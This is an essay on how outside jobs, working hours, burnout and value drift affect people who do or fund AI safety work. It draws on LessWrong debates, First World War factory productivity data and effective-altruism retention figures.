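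Yudkowsky told cousin_it that he would pay attention if cousin_it did equally interesting things in his free time. Cousin_it later reported that the remark had partly prompted his last two posts on the site. While he was writing them, he and his colleagues at his day job also launched a website with daily maps of the forest fires then burning in Russia. It drew 40,000 visitors a day for a while, and emergency teams used it. Nesov still thought that hard problems needed thousands of hours of preparation.

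The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of work. Someone thinking about decision theory mainly needs long quiet stretches, and a job that takes one day a week leaves plenty of them. A team that tests AI models needs its members at work at the same time, and far more safety work is like that now than in 2010. Each hour spent on a demanding day job probably takes away at least an hour of that kind of work.

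### Part-time work instead of a university post

A few months later, Kaj Sotala asked LessWrong's readers for advice in *Best career models for doing research?* (2010). He wanted to do research that would help save the world, but suspected that a university was a poor place to do it, because young academics work on other people's ideas for years and senior ones spend much of their time on teaching, administration and grant applications. He calculated that at the recommended rates for freelance journalists in Finland, where he lived, he could work for one week a month and do research for the other three.

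If that worked, he would spend three-quarters of his working time on research. That is more than a professor has if she spends half her time on teaching and administration. Compared with a post like hers, the outside job would add research hours.

Sotala also expected more freedom to choose his topics and a cleaner separation between earning and thinking, but he expected it to be harder to meet other researchers, get past journal paywalls and make himself work. He wasn't sure whether being able to take time off more easily would help, since he could do so when he was stressed but also when he was just lazy.

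One reader recommended programming for a university department, a low-stress job that comes with access to journals. A postdoctoral researcher suggested getting a doctorate first, since a scholarship can pay for four years of fairly self-directed research, and an honorary post afterwards would give a freelancer library access and perhaps a desk.

Others thought Sotala was wrong to focus on free time. One wrote that people who plan to work alone greatly underestimate how much others have already done and how much they would learn from very able colleagues. Another listed what an apprentice picks up, including experienced researchers' small tricks and the habit of rigor. Three free weeks a month are worth little to someone who spends them on a problem that others solved ten years ago. This objection seems strongest for beginners, since a researcher who already knows the field and has colleagues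 to talk to could lose much less by going part-time.

### Three models of an hour

The view that outside work is wasted effort depends on hours being fully interchangeable. If they are, a researcher who could spend 50 hours a week on safety but uses ten of them for something else loses ten hours of research.

In a second model, work has diminishing returns. A researcher's fiftieth hour of the week produces less than her tenth because she is tired and has already done the most useful tasks. If her last ten hours produce only as much as four fresh ones, she loses only four fresh hours' worth of research by giving them up.

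In a third model, some time away from research is restorative and makes a researcher's remaining hours more productive, because she sleeps more, makes fewer mistakes or notices that she has been working on the wrong thing. If she takes off ten of her 50 hours, her total output doesn't fall as long as she gets enough extra done in the other 40. If every hour is equally productive, she has to get 25% more done in those 40 hours to make up for the lost ten. If the last ten hours would have produced only as much as four of the others, 10% more is enough.

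As Yudkowsky complained, outside work can also take away more time than the hours spent on it. An hour-long client call might ruin a whole afternoon for someone trying to prove a theorem. Counting each hour of outside work as one hour lost to AI safety can therefore understate the loss as well as overstate it.

### Evidence from munitions factories

Much of the best evidence on long hours comes from British factories in the First World War. The government had suspended limits on working time, and some men worked more than 90 hours a week. In 1915 it set up a committee to study workers' health and efficiency, whose investigators copied hours and output from factory records. The economist Pencavel reanalysed their figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

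His main data cover four groups in one large factory, mostly in 1916: about 100 women and 56 men shaping parts of fuses, 40 women cutting screw threads, and 15 youths boring caps. The data include 122 weekly averages, ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours of work. Most of the workers were paid by the piece, so their employer had good reason to count what they made.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A curve with that shape gives roughly the following output, measured in hours of work at the below-49 rate.

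| Hours worked in the week | Approximate output |
|---|---|
| 42 | 42 |
| 49 | 49 |
| 56 | 54 |
| 63 | 56 |
| 70 | 54 |

Working 63 hours instead of 49 added about as much output as seven ordinary hours would, and working another seven hours slightly reduced total output.

For the same total hours, people produced about 10% less in a week without Sunday off. Pencavel estimated that working eight hours a day for six days produced slightly more than working ten hours a day for seven. His follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), examined how one week's hours affected the next week's work. He argued that a long week tires people more and leaves them less time to recover, so their later work suffers.

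For most people with a side project, these findings suggest that working fewer hours reduces output, though people sometimes cite such findings to show the opposite. If the researcher works 40 hours from Monday to Friday, another eight on Saturday would bring her to 48, still within the range where every hour adds its full amount of output. Her Saturday business would then displace a whole day of research, assuming she would otherwise have done research. If she had already worked 56 hours by Friday night, eight more would add less than two ordinary hours' worth of output, so the field would lose very little to the business.

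But the business is work too, so if it takes her only free day and the munitions result applies to her, she might get about a tenth less research done, the equivalent of losing five hours from a 50-hour week. Gardening or seeing friends that day would probably be better for her research than running a company.

Output also varied within the day. Another investigator had recorded the hourly output of women doing heavy work on shells, in shifts with ten and a half hours of actual work. In Pencavel's more flexible models, output per hour rose for the first four and a half to six hours and then fell. An engineer who starts his safety research at eight in the evening, after a full day at the bank, may be doing it when he is least productive.

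It is uncertain how far this applies to research. A researcher can't count ideas the way a factory counts shells, and one good idea may be worth more than a year of ordinary ones. Concentration may fade well before 49 hours, or someone absorbed in a problem may keep going much longer than a woman lifting shells. Pencavel warned that the threshold differs between people and jobs. He found no decline for 43 individual women at two other workshops, though most of them worked 45 hours or less. He also thought his figures might understate fatigue, because they left out people who fell ill and the rest may have pushed themselves for the war.

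Very long work weeks probably produce less than they appear to, though no one knows exactly how many hours an AI researcher can work before this happens.

### Earning time to think

Some people do outside work to fund time on AI safety later. In the 2018 LessWrong post *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon describes asking Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, what people should do with money they wanted to give to AI safety. Critch answered that anyone with enough savings to live on for three years should quit their job and fund themselves to study AI full-time, work out what needed doing, and do it.

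Raemon found this a little extreme and added several conditions. The three years had to be comfortable. People were meant to stop earning for between six months and two years, rather than all three, so that they wouldn't start to worry about money. They also had to be good at directing themselves and not already be doing something equally important. Raemon later clarified that they didn't have to become researchers and might be more useful as managers or founders.

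Critch had two main reasons. He thought the field had too few people who understood both the technology and the politics of organisations, so he couldn't delegate complicated tasks to anyone. He also thought uninterrupted work had increasing returns, meaning a four-hour block is worth more than eight separate half-hours, and a whole week is worth even more. This supports Yudkowsky's side of the 2010 dispute, but it also supports doing outside work in long blocks, as Sotala planned to, instead of for a few hours every day.

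Runway can take a long time to build. Someone who saves half her take-home pay gains one year of runway for each year she works, so she needs to work three years to save the three years of runway Critch advises. If she expects dangerous AI in five years, that is most of the time she has. A shorter runway could still be valuable, because many newcomers to AI safety go from one temporary fellowship to another and have to cover the gaps.

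Critch thought it was easier for people to fund themselves than for donors to fund them, because donors can't easily tell who would use the time well and will attract people who only want the money. But a person who pays for her own research doesn't have to convince anyone that it is worth doing, so nobody may tell her when it isn't. Critch's remedy was to write plans down and show them to between two and four people who think differently from one another.

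He also recommended spending money to save time, on taxis, food delivery or a personal assistant. Suppose the researcher can earn $100 after tax for an hour of consulting, and a cleaner charges $30 an hour. One hour of consulting pays for more than three hours of housework. If she spends those three hours on research, the field gains two hours after subtracting the hour of consulting. This stops working once she runs out of chores, or if her salary already covers the cleaner.

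### Independence from funders

Outside income can also make research more honest. A reader of *Best career models for doing research?* called it "crazy" to base one's income on making research progress. It is hard to stay objective when your food and rent depend on other people accepting your ideas. A researcher in this position will also choose projects that are likely to succeed over riskier ones that would do more good on average, because she may not get her next grant if a project fails.

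An independent income matters more in a field with few large donors. A researcher who earns her living by programming for a hospital can criticise Coefficient Giving or Anthropic without risking her income. If she thinks a popular line of research is useless, she can say so and work on something else. She gives up perhaps half her research time for that freedom, which seems a lot to give up for someone running routine experiments, but reasonable for someone whose main contribution is pointing out other people's mistakes.

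How much independence outside work provides depends on the job. An engineer at Google who studies AI safety in the evenings may be less free to criticise Google than a researcher living on a grant. Income from an ordinary business can also disappear, and a founder will probably have little attention left for alignment research during a bad quarter. Savings are more reliable because nobody can withdraw them in response to a critical paper.

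### Social costs, burnout and guilt

The post that started the 2010 dispute was about the social pressure people face for doing safety work. Roko borrowed the idea from economics that a small group whose members each stand to lose a lot will lobby harder than a large group whose members each gain a little. An altruist takes time and money from a few people close by and spreads the benefit over billions of strangers, who don't notice. Meanwhile, friends think the altruist is odd and partners object. Roko said he had suffered this himself, and that someone important in the field had come under pressure from a partner to do less.

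His evidence was thin. Apart from these two cases, he cited studies of status and happiness, and of how thoughts of romance change people's spending, which relate to his claim only indirectly. One commenter replied that partners want attention and resent anything that takes it away, altruistic or not. That seems right, so a researcher who adds a business to a full-time safety job may make things worse at home. Roko granted that someone who gave the cause only a small share of their spare mental energy would not have this problem. Concern about AI is also much less strange now than in 2010, so it probably harms people's status less.

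Exhaustion is easier to document. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes people on a residency programme who became isolated or burnt out. It cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and covered several fields, so these percentages may be well off for AI safety. People who are struggling may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Even at half the reported rate, burnout would be common enough to affect how many hours people in the field work.

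Raemon wrote in 2018 that, with ten or twenty years to go, people should pace themselves as if for a marathon. Raemon had reacted to the danger from AI by becoming increasingly miserable for three years, and had seen others do the same.

On the munitions curve, someone who works 56 hours a week instead of 45 produces about 20% more. If she burns out and leaves after three years, she has done as much as a colleague working 45 hours does in about 3.6 years, so the colleague overtakes her during the fourth year. But if dangerous AI arrives within three years, she will have done more than the colleague. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* similarly argues that skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but that someone who has a year should sleep, and that life in a long emergency should look mostly normal.

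The right number of hours also depends on the kind of work. An engineer on a project with a clear plan and a one-year deadline might reasonably work 60 hours a week. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to work on needs time for new ideas to occur to her, and may do worse if she fills every hour.

Many people feel guilty about leisure however many hours they work. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* argues that nobody has a duty to feel bad about the danger or to put off relaxing until it is gone. A reader asked whether this meant giving up on scenarios where AI comes very soon. It doesn't have to, because someone can choose to work hard for two years without feeling guilty when they stop for dinner. Guilt might push a few people to do more, but they also feel it during the time they need for recovery.

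*A defence of slowness at the end of the world* defends leisure that isn't useful, such as drinking three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday or watching the same television shows again and again. Its author values these things for themselves, even if there may not be much time left. A person who agrees doesn't need evidence that rest improves productivity to justify a lazy Sunday, and can admit that it sometimes takes an hour away from research.

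### When rest becomes an excuse

If time off can count as a contribution to AI safety, people can justify almost anything that way. The engineer could describe a year of surfing as recovery, and the researcher could describe her software business as a refreshing change. Those claims would be hard to disprove because nobody can measure how refreshed someone is.

The more time an outside activity takes, the more it has to improve the remaining work hours to make up for the loss. Someone who gives up two hours of a 50-hour week needs to be only about 4% more productive in the rest, even if every hour counts equally. Someone who gives up 25 hours needs to be twice as productive in the other 25. An evening of football easily makes up for the time it takes. A second job that takes half the week almost certainly doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the money or skills it brings justify it.

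If a walk and a good night's sleep would restore a researcher just as well as a day spent on her business, then rest isn't a reason to run the business, though she may have other good reasons. The claim that outside work is restful is more believable when the work differs from her job in the way she needs. Someone who manages people all week might find it restful to write a novel alone in the mornings, but more screen work on Saturdays is unlikely to help a tired programmer.

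She could also close the business for a couple of months and record how she spends the time. If she spends her Saturdays on research and still does as much as usual during the week, the business was taking a day a week from safety research. If she watches television, or starts Monday more tired than before, it probably wasn't. Two months is a short trial, and she will be tempted to interpret the result in favour of the work she enjoys more, so it would help to ask a colleague who doesn't know when the business was closed to judge her research.

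## Whether the money and skills return to safety work

The fifth premise is that the money and skills gained from outside work will not return to safety work. Suppose the engineer has saved $2 million by 2036 and gives none of it to AI safety. The field loses the money whatever his reasons are, but the best way to prevent this depends on why he didn't give.

He may have stopped caring. This is value drift, a change in a person's aims or commitment that stops them doing what they once intended. A reasoned change of mind can look similar. If he studies the subject and concludes that pandemics are a greater danger than AI, he still has the aim he had at twenty-five, and his younger self might have agreed given the same evidence. AI safety loses a donor, but the world may be no worse off. He may find it hard to tell which has happened himself, because someone who would like to keep his money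 will find the arguments for keeping it unusually convincing.

He may also care as much as ever but get used to spending more. Suppose he starts out taking home $250,000 a year, living on $100,000 and giving away $150,000. If his take-home pay rises by 3% a year and his spending by 10%, after ten years he can give only about $77,000 a year, even though he never decided to give less.

Or he may still be planning to give next year. Until he does, nobody else can tell whether he has drifted, and if dangerous AI comes first, the delay harms safety as much as a refusal would have.

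*Concrete Ways to Reduce Risks of Value Drift and Lifestyle Drift*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the term "lifestyle drift" for when people's circumstances change but their values don't. One effective altruist wrote that after she had a baby, people who had known her for years assumed she no longer cared about having an impact, though nobody assumed this about the baby's father. She worried that people had stopped telling her about opportunities, which could make the assumption come true.

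### How many people stay committed

The best-known count, in Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), covers only 38 people, whom he had met in his first year in the effective altruism movement. All had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking a giving pledge or running a local group. Savoie sorted them by how large a part altruism played in their lives, using donations of 50% and 10% of income as rough labels. Five years later, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group were still at about the same level.

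Of the 38 people, 17 (45%) remained, which is what would be left if 15% dropped out each year. Some of the other 21 may have cut back without leaving altogether. But Savoie included only people he had kept in touch with, and he thought he was more likely to lose touch with those who left, so the true dropout rate could be higher. The people he spoke to often cited a move, a new job, marriage or children as reasons. Most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

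A constant yearly drop-out rate leaves the following shares of people still committed.

| Yearly drop-out rate | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

In the earlier formula for waiting, a dollar given after five years is worth 41 cents if h is 5%, but only 25 cents if h is 15%.

Giving What We Can has far more data. Its members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire, and many record their gifts on its website. *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year. The share fell to about 30% after five years, then levelled off at around 28%. Those who kept recording gave about $8,500 a year on average, and in recent groups of pledgers that amount held roughly steady over time.

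Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some of the missing people may still be giving. Whitfield and his colleagues surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and 28 of the 48 who did said they had in fact given. The team then chased 50 of those who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure for their donations to highly effective charities, and all six said zero. Two others said they had given something but didn't say how much. If the six are typical, only about 40% of pledgers gave to such charities that year. (The evaluation goes on to say that 40% may not be giving, but its own figures imply 60%.)

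Six people are far too few to settle the question, and most of those who answered the second survey either planned to give later or had no income that year. Other problems with the data make pledgers look more reliable than they are. The figures leave out people who formally resigned their pledge, and until recently the website kept recording a recurring gift after the payments had stopped, unless the donor cancelled the entry.

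The next evaluation, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, found that pledgers drop out faster than previously estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. A charity that loses half its donors may therefore lose less than half its income.

The most encouraging figures come from the team that started the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011. In 2018 a commenter on Savoie's post looked up all 17 members and judged that about 75% were still highly dedicated after six and a half years, a loss of about 4% a year. The other quarter seems to be four people the commenter could find nothing about, one of whom was working for the Centre again by 2022. Another reader called the founding team the best possible case, since founders are unusually committed. One of the 17 replied that the team had been student volunteers doing perhaps five hours a week.

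In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) reviewed several such samples and concluded that highly engaged people drop out less often than he had thought. He also expected the rate to fall the longer someone has been involved, so a rate measured over a year or two is a poor guide to the next ten. In the pledge data, for example, Whitfield's fitted curve has the number of pledgers recording gifts falling by about a quarter between the first year and the second. If that pace continued, only 3% of all pledgers would still be recording gifts ten years after their first, but the actual figure is about 28%.

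So the fifth premise is false if it means that nothing returns to safety work. A weaker version, that much of what people intend to give never reaches it, is well supported.

### What this means for people earning for safety

None of these samples consists of people who took outside jobs to fund AI safety, and the difference matters. Savoie counted someone who switched from funding MIRI to funding malaria nets as still committed, and a pledger can make the same switch without breaking the pledge, but AI safety would lose the donor in both cases. Someone who leaves the effective altruism movement, however, may still worry about AI and give money to reduce the danger.

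The engineer's job also matters. Of the founding team members the commenter judged still dedicated, most worked for effective-altruist or closely related organisations, where their colleagues shared their aims. In a comment on Savoie's post, Todd wrote that he would expect an employee of such an organisation to stay involved longer than someone who plans to give away 50% of their income but has no good friends in the community. The engineer's colleagues at the bank will mostly spend what they earn.

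His plan to save for ten years is riskier still, because it depends on a single decision at the end. If he gives at the end of every year, with a 10% chance each year of losing interest for good, he can expect to make 5.9 of his ten yearly gifts. If he saves everything until the end, he has a 35% chance of still wanting to give, so he can expect to give only 3.5 years' worth on average. He may also find it harder to part with $2 million at once than with $150,000.

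Skills can also fail to return to safety work. Savoie gives the example of someone who plans to build career capital for eight years and then take an altruistic job. If 10% of such people drop out each year, only 43% will ever take the job. The risk of dropping out makes even a short detour harder to justify. Someone with 20 useful years left who takes a two-year detour needs an 11% gain in output to make up for the lost time. If she has a 10% chance of dropping out in each of those two years, she needs a 37% gain.

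That comparison is too generous to safety jobs because it assumes she would certainly have stayed in one. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 effective altruists, most of whom reported no significant drift. Those who did often blamed burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. Burnout is at least as great a risk in a safety organisation as in a bank. If 5% of people in safety jobs would also leave in each of those two years, the detour has to raise her output by 25% instead of 37%.

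Drift can also be harder to notice in a safety worker. If the engineer stops donating, his bank statements will show it, but a researcher who loses interest in the danger may keep her job for years, choosing topics that are easy to publish, and people will still count her as part of the field.

### Believing what pays

Marcus Abramovitch, a donor, warned that many people would like to be told they have a duty to get rich. He was replying to *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* (The Sailor, 2025), by the military officer who was considering a £250,000 finance job. Abramovitch wrote that he had seen a "shocking" number of people who said they were earning to give but didn't seem to give much, particularly to AI safety. He thought people should correct slightly against any argument for making money and investing it to make more.

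This is one man's impression, not based on a count. Some of the people he had in mind may give anonymously or be saving to give later. But the incentive he describes is real, and a plan to invest first and give later is especially vulnerable to it, because for years people who intend to give will behave the same way as people who don't.

The officer was confident that he would not drift more than trivially, even if he became "ludicrously wealthy", because he had resisted serious temptations before. He may be right about himself. But Jurczyk (2020), in *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA*, found that effective altruists tend to think drift is most likely in the general population, less likely among effective altruists, and least likely in themselves. They can't all be less likely to drift than the average effective altruist. Since most of the people Savoie spoke to had been confident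 too, the engineer should probably start from the drop-out rate of people like him and adjust it only a little for how sure he feels.

Safety workers have flattering beliefs too. A researcher may like to think that nobody else could do her work and that the future depends on it. This belief gives her status among her friends and excuses her from dull or unpleasant jobs that might fund several researchers. Yudkowsky had a similar motive in 2002, when he argued that he should do the work he most wanted to do while other people paid for it. Neither his motive nor the engineer's salary makes their arguments wrong. People can only check the reasoning, preferably with help from someone who gains nothing from the answer.

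They can also look at what a person already does. If the engineer gives $50,000 in his first year at the bank, that is better evidence that he means it than giving nothing and promising $2 million in 2036, because he has already given up some money. This test would be unfair to a founder who draws no salary, but the engineer is paid. A safety researcher can test herself similarly by asking her employer who it would hire if she left, and taking the answer seriously even if it is disappointing.

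### Making it harder to drift

The simplest precaution is to give every year, and Savoie recommends making it automatic. An employer can send part of each month's pay to charity before the employee sees it, so the donations continue unless the employee stops them. The engineer could still cancel, so this protects him better against gradual neglect than against a real loss of interest. A founder usually has no cash to give, but she may be able to give away some of her shares while they are worth little. She then can't take them back if they become valuable.

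For people who don't yet know where to give, Savoie suggests a donor-advised fund, which stops them from later spending the money on themselves (his example is a fancier wedding). But they can still delay giving the money away, or give it to a cause other than safety, such as an opera house. When Whitfield tried to estimate how much of pledgers' giving went to effective charities, he left out gifts to donor-advised funds because he couldn't tell where the money ended up.

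These accounts have another disadvantage for someone who might change careers. If a safety group offers the engineer a low-paid job in 2029, he can't live on money he has already locked away for charity. He would do better to keep a year or two of living expenses outside the fund and put the rest in.

Public pledges are weaker because nobody can enforce them. Neither Giving What We Can's pledge nor the one Anthropic's founders made is a legal contract. From surveys of pledgers, Whitfield estimated that about a third of the money they give would not have gone to charity without Giving What We Can. For the largest donors he surveyed, the share was about 14%. Both figures depend on pledgers' guesses about what they would have given otherwise, and on an assumption about those who didn't reply. They suggest that pledging leads some people to give more, while many others pledge money they would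 have given anyway.

People who take a trial pledge before the lifelong one are much more likely to keep giving, according to Giving What We Can. The trial may build a habit, or it may screen out people who would have stopped giving. Either way, someone unsure of their commitment can test it by giving for a year before planning a career around donating.

Friends may do more than promises to prevent drift. Jurczyk found that people who felt connected to the effective altruism community seemed less likely to drift, though this could be partly because people who lose interest stop turning up. Still, an evening a month with safety researchers would take little of the engineer's time. It might also make it harder for him to admit it if he stops agreeing with them. Savoie goes further and suggests choosing qualifications that are of little use outside altruistic work, such as a degree in development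 economics instead of economics. This works badly in AI safety, because AI companies would pay a lot to hire a researcher who can train advanced models.

The engineer can also set a date for changing course, with conditions that somebody else can check. He might tell a friend that he will leave the bank on 1 January 2030 if he has given away less than $400,000 by then, or if he has turned down a job at a safety group only because of the money. The friend can't force him to leave. Banks and start-ups pay bonuses in the spring or hand over shares after four years, so there will always be another payment worth waiting for. He should therefore allow himself to bring the date forward if AI advances faster than he expected, but never to push it back.
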